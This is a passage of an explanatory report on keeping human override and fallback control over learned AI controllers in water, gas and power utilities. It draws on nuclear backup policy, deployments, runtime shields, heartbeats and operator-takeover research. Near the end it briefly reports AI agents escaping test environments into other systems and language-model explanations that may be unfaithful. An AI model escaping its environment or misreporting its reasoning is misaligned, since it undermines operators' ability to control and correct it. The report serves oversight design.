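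The manual controls caused more disagreement. *Digital Instrumentation and Control Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations* (Campbell, 2022) set out the position of the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry. The institute's draft policy had only three points. It treated manual action as one possible measure and did not separately require controls in the control room. The staff refused to drop that requirement because, without those controls, a common-cause failure could leave operators unable to control the critical functions by hand. The commission kept the requirement but also allowed a different approach, which the staff had not proposed.

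The controls do not have to be hardwired. The staff wanted to require hardwiring in 1993, but the commission made it general guidance for case-by-case decisions and dropped a requirement for safety-grade equipment, although other regulations still set quality standards for some manual controls. In 2022 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards still called manual backup that does not depend on software an important principle. A separate digital panel can nevertheless qualify if it is unlikely to share the main system's fault. By the same reasoning, a conventional PLC could be a diverse backup for a neural network, but a second connection to the same controller could not, even if it used an older cable.

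The policy may change again. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reported a 553-page proposal in July. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reported in September that proposed changes would apply to both existing and new plants and make more use of risk calculations.

### Showing that people have enough time

A plant can count a manual action as its backup only if it shows that operators can complete the action in time. The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering* (2016) explains how to show this. Engineers first calculate the time available from how the plant would behave during the event. They then estimate the time required, step by step, from the first alarm to the last control, including diagnosis, communication and any travel. The time available must exceed the time required, with a margin for error. One acceptable margin is the longest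 time operators would need to recover from any single credible mistake.

Suppose that operators have 24 minutes to start emergency cooling by hand. They need 3 minutes to notice that the automatic start has failed and confirm it on the separate displays, 6 to diagnose the event and find the procedure, 3 to operate the controls and 2 to check that water is flowing, for a total of 14 minutes. The mistake that takes longest to correct is opening the wrong procedure, which adds 8 minutes. With that margin the action takes 22 minutes, which is within the limit. But the time available exceeds the time required by only 10 minutes, and the NRC examines an action more closely when that difference is under about 30 minutes.

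The plant then has all five of its crews perform the action on a full simulator. They take 11, 12, 13, 14 and 17 minutes. The average of 13.4 minutes is within the estimate, but every crew must also finish in time once the margin is added. The slowest crew takes 25 minutes with the 8-minute margin, which is too long, so the action fails. The plant would have to change its design or procedures and try again, or automate the action.

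The trials should include different digital failures and faults in the operators' displays. Crews work at the staffing level assumed in the analysis. If somebody has to act outside the control room, the trial uses the real equipment or an accurate copy and accounts for travel and lighting. Afterwards the plant doesn't have to repeat the full trials, but it must keep checking that operators can still perform the action. The yearly pipeline test has no comparable pass mark. A company can learn from it that a crew reached a valve, but the result means little until somebody works out how soon the crew had to get there.

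### The nuclear controls beside the serial console

| Test | Serial console | Nuclear manual controls |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | Avoids the network if the technician plugs in on site | Independent of the digital protection system and unlikely to share its faults |
| Priority | Depends on the local/remote switch and the device's logic | Follows a documented order, with protection functions first |
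| Reach | Needs a working controller | Connects downstream of equipment the fault could disable |
| Time | May require a journey to the site | Operators are already in the control room and must show they can act in time |
| Practice | Routine maintenance on working devices | Training, written procedures and simulator trials with failures |

The nuclear controls differ most from the serial console in reach, because the console depends on the device's firmware. They also do better on time and practice, and much of that advantage comes from the staff around them. The same panel in an unstaffed pumping station would still have reach, but nobody would be there to see the displays.

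The policy is good evidence that a regulator can define an override channel precisely enough to inspect, but it does not show how often crews would succeed in a real software failure. The NRC treats these failures as too unlikely for a plant's basic design to cover fully. A learned controller might make bad decisions more often, so its operators could need their override during routine operation, not just in rare emergencies.

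### Cost, complexity and unwanted starts

Campbell argues that mandatory diversity makes plants buy, engineer and maintain extra equipment, which discourages them from replacing obsolete controls with more reliable digital ones. One utility reported that digital upgrades to its feedwater and turbine controls had cut the associated emergency shutdowns by 74 to 95%. Those controls were not safety systems, and the institute represents companies that would pay for the backups. Even so, an override requirement that keeps a better controller out of service loses the safety benefit of that controller. The requirement would also be a heavier burden for a water or power company with hundreds of sites than for a nuclear plant with one control room.

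Campbell also notes that diversity does not correct a wrong requirement. If engineers give two different systems the same mistaken specification, both will do the wrong thing and still pass their tests. He cites research in which requirement errors were the leading contributor to the nuclear plant events examined. This is a serious weakness in automatic backups. A person at a separate panel has a better chance of noticing that the plant isn't behaving as expected, though a procedure based on the same specification could mislead them too.

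Extra equipment can also make a plant harder to understand. Campbell refers to aviation experts who found that complexity from diverse systems had contributed to errors leading to accidents. A new control path can also start a pump by mistake. The NRC requires applicants to analyse unwanted starts as well as failures to start, because an unwanted start may be more dangerous. In a substation, an override panel that opened a breaker by accident might cause the power cut it was meant to prevent. The panel therefore needs protection against mistakes, such as a guarded switch or a second action to confirm the command.

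### A reactor can stop

Reactor operators can aim for a safe condition in which the reactor is shut down and still being cooled, because the fuel gives off heat even after shutdown. They do not have to keep generating electricity through the separate controls, since other power stations can usually make up the loss.

Grid and water operators have to keep the supply going, so staff who take over from an AI controller may have to make adjustments for days. By contrast, a reactor operator's first task is to start a few protective functions, which the plant's equipment then carries out.

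A utility could still copy the NRC's method of choosing a short list of critical functions. A waterworks might decide that staff must always be able to maintain pressure in the mains, limit the chlorine dose and stop a tank from overflowing. Each function would need a gauge and a control that work without the learned controller, and a timed trial in which a normal shift crew uses them. A fallback controller could handle the other functions.

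## Learned controllers in service and how operators switch them out

South Korea's waterworks are the clearest case of learned controllers in everyday utility service. K-water, the state water company, uses AI to set chemical doses and valve openings at more than 40 treatment plants. A gas processing plant in Saudi Arabia also runs partly on learned controllers. In electricity, most published work describes simulations, trials and tools that advise operators.

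Utilities have published little about how their staff take back control from learned controllers. Much fuller accounts are available for data-centre cooling and a Japanese chemical plant, though both are outside the power, water and gas sectors.

### Water, gas and power in late 2026

K-water first piloted AI control at its Hwaseong plant, from January 2021 to April 2022. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) describes AI control of all eight treatment processes, including intake, filtration and disinfection. Every one to five minutes, the software analyses live measurements and sends out new valve openings, dosing rates and equipment schedules. To dose coagulant, a chemical that makes fine dirt clump together and settle, the software first sorts the incoming water into one of ten types. A model then predicts the dose, and the plant delivers it automatically. Most of the models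 Shin names are decision trees or similar statistical models, which are far smaller than language models.

Outside visitors have seen the plant operating. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *A1-HRD 17th Meeting* (2025) reports that people have minimal involvement in setting the dosing rates. The American Water Works Association (AWWA) lists inlet valves, chemical dosing, filtration and energy use among the AI's tasks. Shin puts the number of plants with the system at 43, while *Deploying generative AI in security-sensitive operational environments using AI OS 'Runway'*, from the software supplier MakinaRocks, puts it at 44.

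Shin doesn't describe a way for staff to take over from the AI. He presents it as an addition to existing human-operated systems, so a conventional mode probably remains. Blue Dot Network, an infrastructure certification scheme, lists it as a strength in *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant Background* that the system "eliminates reliance on manual intervention during crises". But staff would still need to intervene in a crisis that the AI had caused.

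Elsewhere in Korea, Daejeon's waterworks planned to have AI-controlled coagulant dosing in full operation at one plant from May 2025 (Asia Business Daily, *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*). The company SK ecoplant has reported only in-house experiments at a wastewater works, where it says AI cut the air blowers' electricity use by 37.2% (Asia Business Daily, *SK Ecoplant "AI Efficiently Manages Water Treatment Facilities and Incinerators"*).

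In gas, the main case is Aramco's Fadhili plant, where several learned agents from the Japanese supplier Yokogawa control the unit that removes acid gases from raw natural gas (*Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents*, Gas Processing News, 2025). Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, then connected them to the plant's existing control system to use its safety functions. *Yokogawa Electric Deploys AI Solution at Aramco's Fadhili Gas Plant* (Cook, 2025) reports savings of 10 to 15% in steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs the acid gases. These are early figures from a supplier's project, and a detailed evaluation was still under way according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*. Fadhili is a processing plant, so it is weak evidence about controlling a pipeline or a city's gas network.

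The electricity projects are less advanced. The US government is funding AI tools to support grid operators in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*). A partnership with Microsoft is working on automated reactor control (Larson, 2026, *Microsoft's $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center*). In a demonstration, engineers adjusted a research reactor's power remotely and automatically (Patel, 2026, *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*). A power company may be running a learned controller without having announced it.

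A learned controller can do well in simulation and worse in service. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) reports tests of a controller trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error. Over 90 simulated days, its operating costs were 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 8.8 for conventional rules. On the real system, they were 8.6 cents for the learned controller and 8.3 for the rules. The learned controller's deviation on the measure of supply security rose from 0.9 kelvin in simulation to 3.5 on the real system, while the rules stayed at 1.1. The real test lasted only three days, but the simulator, although calibrated, gave misleading results for supply security, which matters most to a utility.

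### Data-centre cooling and a chemical plant

Google put AI in direct control of cooling at several of its data centres in 2018. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains that neural networks in the cloud receive a snapshot of the cooling system every five minutes and choose the settings they predict will use the least energy. Operators can exit AI control at any time, and the site then returns to its conventional rules. Google claimed average energy savings of about 30%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the system as confirmed reinforcement learning because there is no public primary source, but it is a learned controller either way.

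*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives much more detail about a related system at a university and a mixed-use building. Every five minutes, the system chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps running. Over three months at each site, control alternated daily between the AI and conventional rules from the building-controls company Trane. Cooling used 9% less energy under the AI at one site and 13% less at the other.

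At the ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, a Yokogawa AI controller works two valves on a distillation column. Operators used to adjust them about every 15 minutes. *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article produced with Yokogawa's support, describes how staff first spent six months reviewing the AI's suggestions and typing the ones they accepted into the control system. The AI then ran the valves alone for 35 days in early 2022. Yokogawa (2023) announced a year later that the plant had formally adopted the controller, which has now been in service for more than four years. ENEOS claims the controller uses about 40% less steam than manual control did.

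The table compares these systems with the two in utility service and with a commercial cooling product from Phaidra. The Phaidra entries are the vendor's own claims, taken from its *Virtual plant operator technology* (2024).

| System | What the AI controls | How often it acts | Limits | What returns it to conventional control | What the override shares with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-water | Eight water treatment processes | Every 1–5 minutes | Not described | Not described | Not described |
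| Fadhili | Acid gas removal | Not described | Safety functions of the existing plant | Not described | Probably the plant's control system |
| Google | Data-centre cooling | Every 5 minutes | One set in the AI, another in the local controller | Operator's choice or a broken safety limit | Fallback rules run on site, away from the cloud; screen not described |
| Trane sites | 12 cooling settings | Every 5 minutes | 59 on its actions, 24 on measurements | Operator's switch, a badly broken limit or no permitted action | The building management system, which also receives the AI's settings |
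| Phaidra | Cooling setpoints | Not described | Permitted setpoint ranges | Kill switch, lost connection, drifting sensor, wrongly configured limits or detected attack | Fallback is local; screen not described |
| ENEOS | Two valves | Not described | Rule-based limits | Operator's decision | Probably the plant's control system |

At Google and the Trane sites, the AI sends settings to conventional equipment that can run without it. The fallback controller is therefore partly separate from the AI, and if the cloud service fails, the site can still use its own control rules. The operator's switch is less separate. At the Trane sites it is part of the building management system, so a fault in that system could disable the switch along with the rest of it. None of the accounts describes a separate panel like the one in a nuclear control room.

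Mark Robens of Siemens Energy argues in *Trusted Control Is the Foundation for AI in Power Generation* (Larson, 2026) that AI in power plants depends on trusted control. Siemens Energy sells control systems, but the better-documented cases support his argument. In each, operators can switch off the AI because a conventional system is already in place to take over.

During the 35-day run at Yokkaichi, operators knew they could stop the AI, but several phoned a colleague to ask whether it was all right to do so. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the AI's unfamiliar valve movements had made them nervous. Operators take longer to switch out an AI when they feel they need permission first.

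### Limits, heartbeats and handovers

To enforce a setpoint limit, the local controller checks each value the AI sends against a stored minimum and maximum before passing it on, and trims or rejects any value outside that range. Many controllers also limit the size of each change. Suppose a waterworks doses chlorine at 1.0 milligram per litre, with a ceiling of 1.5 and a largest step of 0.1 every five minutes. If the AI sends a value of 2.4, the local controller raises the dose only to 1.1. The dose would take another 20 minutes to reach the ceiling, which gives staff time to notice.

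Limits on the AI's actions should be stored outside the AI, because an error in its software could also affect limits stored there. Google's system checks each action against one list of limits in the AI and another at the site. Such lists are hard to write. Luo and colleagues found that facility managers could easily recognise a bad situation but had never had to define every one in advance. Some of the rules conflicted, and when this left the AI with no permitted action, control returned to the conventional system.

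Limits on actions are also easier to enforce than limits on results. The software can guarantee that it will never request a setpoint above 52°F, but whether the water stays below a given temperature depends on the weather, the load and the accuracy of a forecast.

A heartbeat is a signal that the AI sends continuously to show that it is still running. In a simple design, the AI adds one to a counter every second and sends the number with its setpoints. If the number stays the same for, say, 30 seconds, the local controller stops accepting the AI's setpoints and starts the fallback. The counter has to come from the program that makes the decisions, since a separate routine might keep counting after that program had frozen. Even then, a heartbeat only shows whether the AI has stopped or lost its connection, because an AI that is making bad decisions can still update the counter on time.

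When a conventional controller takes over from the AI, it should not jolt the equipment. Suppose the AI has a valve 62% open and the conventional controller would set it to 48%. If the conventional controller has not been tracking the valve's position, it may move the valve 14 percentage points at once, which could send a pressure surge down a pipe. In a smooth transfer, the conventional controller tracks the valve's real position while the AI is in charge. It then starts from 62% and moves, for example, two points a minute, reaching 48% after seven minutes. A gradual transfer also leaves a bad setting partly in place for longer, so an emergency stop may need to skip it.

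The fallback also takes over the plant in whatever condition the AI left it. Luo and colleagues discarded two hours of data after each daily handover so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's results. The effects could be worse at a water utility if its AI had let a reservoir run low to save on electricity. *Risk-Aware Pump Control in Water Supply Systems* (2026) simulates a fallback with an early-morning storage target of about 68% of capacity, as a reserve for the day. This fallback represents the operators who would step in when storage became critical, but it uses perfect forecasts of water demand, so it probably performs better than a real operator called in at short notice.

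It should be harder to return control to the AI than to take it away. At the Trane sites, control could pass from the AI automatically, but a person had to turn the switch to give it back. This meets the priority test because the AI could not resume control on its own when its software recovered.

A controller can also hand over control when it is uncertain. In *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), an agent for local power grids hands over to a conventional optimiser when its uncertainty passes a threshold. The researchers set the threshold using data kept out of training. To catch 95% of the critical situations in those data, for example, they choose the level of uncertainty that 95% of those situations exceed. The guarantee depends on how well the sample represents the grid's conditions, and a situation unlike any in the sample can always arise.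 The method also doesn't give a person any way to intervene.

### A shield for a power grid

A runtime shield is a conventional program that tests each of the AI's proposed actions before the equipment carries it out. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested one in a grid simulator. At each step, a learned policy proposes an action, such as disconnecting a line. The shield simulates the grid one step ahead. If any line would carry more than 98% of its rated load, the shield rejects the action and does nothing instead. (Malik's main text describes a search for a similar, safer action, but the appendix gives this simpler rule.)

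The hardest test forced a line out of service on a small 14-node grid. Each run lasted up to 200 steps and ended early if the grid collapsed. A peak loading above 1 means a line was overloaded.

| Controller, small grid with a line out | Average steps survived | Average peak loading | Actions rejected per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 50.35 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Learned policy with shield | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
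| Two-level policy with shield | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The shield more than tripled the simple policy's survival, a strong result for a single added check. But the average peak loading was still 1.14, well above the limit the shield was meant to enforce, probably because the lost line had already overloaded others. A shield that rejects a bad action and takes no other action can avoid making an overload worse, but it doesn't relieve one.

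The two-level policy, in which the learned part chooses from a short list of broad actions, did best. Its shield rejected an action only once in every four runs, so most of the improvement must come from the policy itself. The same test without the shield would have shown how much the policy contributed, but Malik did not report one.

The shield helped less when no outage was forced. On the small grid, the simple policy survived 164.3 steps alone and 187.6 with the shield. Malik then took controllers trained on the small grid and ran them on a 118-node grid without retraining them.

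| Controller, large grid | Average steps survived | Average peak loading | Actions rejected per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 200.0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Shield with little or no learning | 200.0 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Two-level policy alone | 200.0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Two-level policy with shield | 200.0 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

Every version, including the unshielded policy, lasted the full 200 steps, so this test cannot show that the shield prevents collapse on a large grid. The shield did keep the two-level policy further from the limit. Malik also acknowledges that looking only one step ahead may miss overloads that develop later, and that a real grid would need a fast, reliable model in place of the simulator.

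A shield could make dangerous commands rarer, but a utility would still need an override channel. The shield depends on the same measurements as the AI, so a false reading could cause errors in both. It also gives operators no way to issue their own commands.

### How much time people have

The results of the time test vary widely between processes. In this illustration, an operator in a staffed control room needs two minutes to notice a problem, three to decide what to do and one to switch the AI out, for a total of six. A technician who has to travel needs the same five minutes to notice and decide, plus Dolezilek's half hour to reach and work a manual switch, for a total of 35.

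| Process | Time before harm | Operator in the control room (6 minutes) | Technician sent to the site (35 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short circuit on the grid | 0.1 seconds | Too late | Too late |
| Grid frequency falling 0.2 hertz a second, with a margin of 1 hertz | 5 seconds | Too late | Too late |
| Building warming 0.1°C a minute, with a margin of 2°C | 20 minutes | In time | Too late |
| Reservoir losing 1,000 cubic metres an hour, with 8,000 in reserve | 8 hours | In time | In time |

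In the first two cases, automatic equipment has to act first, so an override must leave that equipment working. For example, generators adjust their output or relays disconnect some customers to stop the fall in frequency. Afterwards, people have to decide what to reconnect and whether to restore the AI's authority.

A person in the control room can act in time to protect the building, but a technician who has to drive there can't, so the utility would need a remote switch or an automatic fallback for an unstaffed site. At the reservoir, either person has enough time if somebody notices the problem early, but the technician will arrive too late if nobody checks the level until the last half hour. The AI's speed also matters. K-water's software makes between 6 and 30 rounds of decisions in half an hour, while Shin says that operators adjusting coagulant by hand take more than 30 minutes to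 respond to a sudden change in water quality.

Grid agents could be much faster. *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026) describes a simulated agent that stays idle until the most heavily loaded line passes a threshold, then chooses how to rearrange the network. On a grid with 36 substations, it averaged less than a millisecond per step. Such an agent leaves operators in charge until the grid is under strain, when they have the least time to check its decisions.

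People can still supervise a fast controller by choosing its goals and limits. *Human-on-the-loop Resilient Control of Inverter-Based Resources Under Actuator Degradation* (Dehghani, Khan and Nazaripouya, 2026) simulates this for inverters, the electronics that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. The controller adjusts power automatically, while an operator sets how far it may let the voltage stray to keep capacity in reserve. The operator does not have to choose instantly, because the choice takes effect over many control cycles.

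Fusion research is the extreme case, because disturbances in the hot gas inside a fusion machine can grow within milliseconds. *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (Hale, 2026) describes software called PACMAN that measures, predicts and issues a command in a cycle of about 20 milliseconds. In five experiments on a machine in San Diego, its tasks included full control of the heating systems and predicting one kind of instability about 200 milliseconds ahead. The software can complete ten cycles in that time, but a focused operator needs seconds to respond. The researchers set the goals, and a final stage of the software enforces the hardware's safety limits before any command goes out. This arrangement is reasonable for a research machine, because its experiments are short and can be ended. A power grid has to keep running, so a controller that fast would need an equally fast conventional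 one ready to replace it.

### How a learned controller differs from an RTU

When an RTU fails, it usually stops responding, reports an impossible value or leaves a relay stuck, and a technician can trace the fault through wires and settings. A learned controller can keep issuing commands that look sensible but have a faulty basis. Early versions of the model that Luo and colleagues used predicted energy use from the conditions alone, without accounting for the actions the controller could take. They looked fine on the usual measure of accuracy, and the team found the fault only by changing one action at a time and checking whether the prediction moved as an engineer would expect.

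K-water's operators have had trouble understanding the reasons for the AI's recommendations, according to MakinaRocks, which is adding a language model to explain them. The explanations may help in daily work, and MakinaRocks has an interest in saying so. But the second model could give a fluent explanation that is wrong, so operators deciding whether to take over would do better with an independent gauge.

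A learned controller's performance can also drift while its program stays the same, because the plant changes. At one of the cooling sites, a sensor in a chiller read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main pipe. The AI learned to set the chiller to 47°F to get water at 45°F, the upper limit. This saved energy, but if a technician had corrected the sensor, the same setting would have produced water 2°F too warm until the AI adapted. An ordinary repair can therefore make a learned controller perform worse, so maintenance staff need to know which faults it has learned to compensate for.

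An RTU keeps its settings until somebody changes them, but the cooling AI retrained every day on the latest data, so operators used to its behaviour in June were dealing with a different model in July. A supplier can also update a model remotely. Staff at Yokkaichi keep their current model and plan to return to it if a new one performs poorly. Returning to an old version is quicker than switching to full manual operation and may be enough when an update has caused the problem.

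Updates are riskier when many plants run the same model, because one bad update reaches them all. This is a form of the common-cause failure that nuclear regulators worry about. A utility may have hundreds of identical RTUs, but each follows its own settings, and a technician usually changes them one site at a time. K-water's 43 plants come from one programme, although Shin describes separate models for each process and does not say whether the plants share them. If they do, a fault could require all 43 control rooms to switch to conventional operation at once, and staff could not help out at a neighbouring plant as they might after an ordinary breakdown.

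Agents built on language models add a difficulty that older controllers did not pose, because they can read and write text, which is what a serial console accepts. The console's format is therefore no barrier to them, as it would be to a dosing model that can only output numbers for a pump. Such agents may come to waterworks soon. Bluefield Research's *K-water Builds Global Momentum with AI-Powered Solutions* (2025) covers an agreement between K-water and OpenAI to develop language models for the water sector and frameworks for autonomous plant operation. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and into other systems.

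A utility that wants to reserve a console for people must not connect the console's port to any network the agent can reach, even through a serial device server.

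## Whether people can still take over

A console that only people can reach is useful only if somebody on shift knows when to use it. That person has to notice that the controller is going wrong, understand the state of the plant, decide to step in, and then run the equipment. Years of reliable automatic control can make each of these steps harder, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* explains that people who supervise a machine that rarely fails become less able to predict what it will do, and may struggle to find the cause when something goes wrong.

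### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account of why operators of automated process plants can struggle to take over. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, including unusual faults. But routine work kept operators in practice, so after automation they are out of practice when they have to handle the mostly hard cases that remain.

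An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. An expert who has only watched screens for several years may overshoot like a beginner, which makes it hard to tell whether the swings come from the original fault or the operator's own corrections.

Operators also forget how the plant behaves unless they use that knowledge and see the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned by running plants manually, and that their successors would never have that experience. Arkansas City's water plant may be a later example, since retired operators helped run it in 2024.

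Operators who watch a controller instead of running the plant can't supervise it reliably. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because they can copy a number without noticing what it is. The plant therefore needs an automatic alarm, and someone then has to notice if the alarm breaks. Operators also can't easily check the controller's decisions, because the company installed it to decide faster than they can and to account for more factors.

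Bainbridge drew on earlier studies rather than running an experiment. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of three fields, found that the ironies she described remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

The argument is strongest for automation that seldom fails. Operators who handle frequent alarms get practice on the job, as the Ukrainian crews did from ordinary faults. A utility whose learned controller works well for years may need to spend more on operator training than one whose operators often have to step in.

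### Slow takeovers and misplaced trust

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) measured takeover delay among 204 students in simulated air traffic control. For half of them, software moved aircraft off a collision course by itself. For the other half, it only highlighted pairs of aircraft that might conflict, and the student decided what to do. The software missed 6 of 30 conflicts in both groups. Students whose software acted by itself took 12.1 seconds longer than the others to resolve the missed conflicts, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how many they resolved.

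A twelve-second delay would matter little at a reservoir, but the delay at a utility may be longer than the experiment suggests. The students had practised controlling the aircraft by hand shortly beforehand, and they had reason to stay alert because the software failed one time in five. An operator might not have run the plant by hand for years. But professionals know their plant far better than students know a simulator.

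Workload mattered as well. Students were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict for each point their workload rose above their own average on a ten-point scale. This is worrying for emergencies, because a fault usually brings more alarms and phone calls just when somebody has to take over.

A person may also notice something odd and still defer to the machine. This tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it is called automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions in a labelling task and were less likely to correct mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Overriding a learned controller usually takes effort too, especially if the operator expects to have to explain the lost savings afterwards.

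Estimates of how often automation bias occurs vary with the people and the task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares US military cadets with the general public in an identification task. People abandoned their first answer for wrong AI advice in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. The evidence was much weaker, or absent, when experts did work that matched their real jobs.

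That is encouraging for control rooms, but only if the operators remain experts. Even a controller that only advises can shape a grid operator's decisions under time pressure, according to *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026).

The clearest figure on how AI affects skill comes from education. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) reports a study in which students who practised with generative AI did better during practice, but scored 17% worse in an exam without it than students who had never used it. These students had failed to learn something rather than forgotten it, so the result is more relevant to a recruit who joins a utility after it adopts AI than to a colleague with twenty years of manual experience.

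### Taking over from a learned controller

A learned controller has no written rules to look up, so an operator may not know what it will do next. An agent built on a language model can write out its reasoning, but *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* warns that this record may not be a faithful or complete explanation.

The controller may also leave the plant in an unfamiliar state. In *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization*, Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024) studied about 40,000 failures on a simulated grid. They ran 1,662 week-long scenarios ten times with each of three agents. One agent did nothing, while the other two combined learning with fixed rules and relieved overloaded lines by changing how lines connect inside substations.

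The two active agents failed in about 70% of runs, compared with 99% for the agent that did nothing. But 61% of one active agent's failures and 58% of the other's fell into a group in which, on average, more than five substations differed from the starting layout, compared with only 10% of the passive agent's failures. The changes didn't necessarily cause the failures, because failures in this group also tended to come later, when the agents had had more time to make changes. Still, an operator who took over at the last moment might have to work with a grid whose layout had already changed this much.

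The effect on an operator's time can be calculated using the "last time to decide", which Mussi, Metelli and colleagues define in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* as the deadline minus the time an action takes to work. Suppose a storm has overloaded a power line, which will disconnect automatically after 15 minutes. The remedy takes 3 minutes, so the operator has to decide within 12. The learned controller has already rearranged six substations, and the operator needs a minute to understand each change.

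| Step | Usual layout | Six substations rearranged |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alarm | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Find the cause | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Understand the present layout | None | 6 minutes |
| Choose a remedy and test it in a simulator | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Total | 8 minutes | 14 minutes |

The operator has four minutes to spare with the usual layout but is two minutes late with the rearranged one. Restoring the usual layout first would take half an hour, at five minutes per substation, so it would not help. The operator might have to leave the controller in charge for the moment, even if its earlier choices had caused the difficulty.

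A better handover could recover most of the lost time. If a screen always listed the six changes and the reason for each, the operator might understand the layout in one minute and be ready after nine minutes. Mussi and colleagues note that operators also need to know which actions are available, since some equipment needs a pause before anyone can switch it again. The screen should also show the available actions, the equipment closest to its limits and the controller's next planned action.

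Operators take time to prepare even when they are taking over from another person. Bainbridge describes manual operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A learned controller can disengage in a second, and the operator then has to learn the same things while correcting the fault.

Bainbridge mentions a suggestion to wire the displays for the most important measurements directly to the plant and use computer screens for detail. Paper instructions also have some value. In *Human Factors in Alarm Response Procedures*, 46 people worked through three control-room tasks, and those with paper instructions had slightly better awareness of the situation than those with digital ones. Paper also works when the network is down.

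Operators may miss a fault even with a good display. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it. If a water main starts to leak, for example, a controller can keep the pressure normal by running the pumps harder, so the operator sees no change until the pumps reach their limit. A conventional controller can do this too, but a learned one may spread the compensation over a dozen settings, so that no single reading looks strange. A separate alarm on the total flow into the district would reveal the leak sooner.

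### Warning people before the controller fails

One remedy is for the controller to alert operators while they still have time to think. In *Learning to run a power network with trust*, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) tested this in a competition on a simulated grid. An alarm counted only if the agent raised it between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout, with 35 minutes as the ideal. In the example above, a warning 35 minutes before the line disconnected would have left even the slower operator 18 minutes to spare.

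Each alarm used a point from an "attention budget" to discourage constant alarms. The budget held at most three points and regained one and a half points a day. The best agent avoided a blackout in 16 of 24 week-long scenarios and gave a valid warning in 5 of its 8 failures. In the other three, its last alarm came too late to count. No human operators took part, so the budget is only a rough stand-in for a person's attention.

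Marot and colleagues also tried simple alarm rules on two other agents in 24 scenarios that all ended in failure. An improved version of the rules gave a valid warning in 21 scenarios for an agent that never acted, but in only 13 for one that tried to relieve overloads. An active agent prevents the obvious failures, and those that remain are harder to foresee. Alarm rules from an older control system may therefore work less well with a learned controller.

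A separate model can monitor the grid instead. The best one that Lehna and colleagues trained predicted with 87% accuracy whether a failure was coming, although it was much less confident 25 minutes ahead than 5 minutes ahead. Half of their examples came from just before a failure and half from tense moments that passed safely, but real failures would be much rarer. If one tense moment in 100 led to a failure and the model were 87% accurate on both kinds of moment, it would give 87 correct warnings and 1,287 false ones in 10,000 tense moments, and operators would soon learn to ignore it.

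It may be better to keep operators involved in decisions all along. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues describe GridOptions, an AI tool in a transmission control room, in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*. The tool shows evidence for and against several options, so operators have to compare them instead of accepting or rejecting a single recommendation. This gives them practice in judging options, but not in finding them without the tool.

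### Manual periods, drills and proof before deployment

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impractical. The suggestion follows from the argument about unused skills, but Bainbridge did not test it.

A plant that switched off its AI for 30 minutes in every eight-hour shift would lose about 6% of the AI's running time. A month without AI each year, the longest exercise that Bochman proposes for waterworks, would take away about 8%. The short periods would do more to keep individual skills fresh, but half an hour is too short to learn how a reservoir behaves over a day. The short periods would also require 2,190 transfers of control a year, each with some chance of a mistake. The month would show whether the utility has enough staff.

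Simulators avoid that risk, but they can only reproduce faults that someone has thought of. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching general strategies for unfamiliar problems. A utility could make the practice more realistic by starting exercises from states that the AI had produced, including some that the operators found strange.

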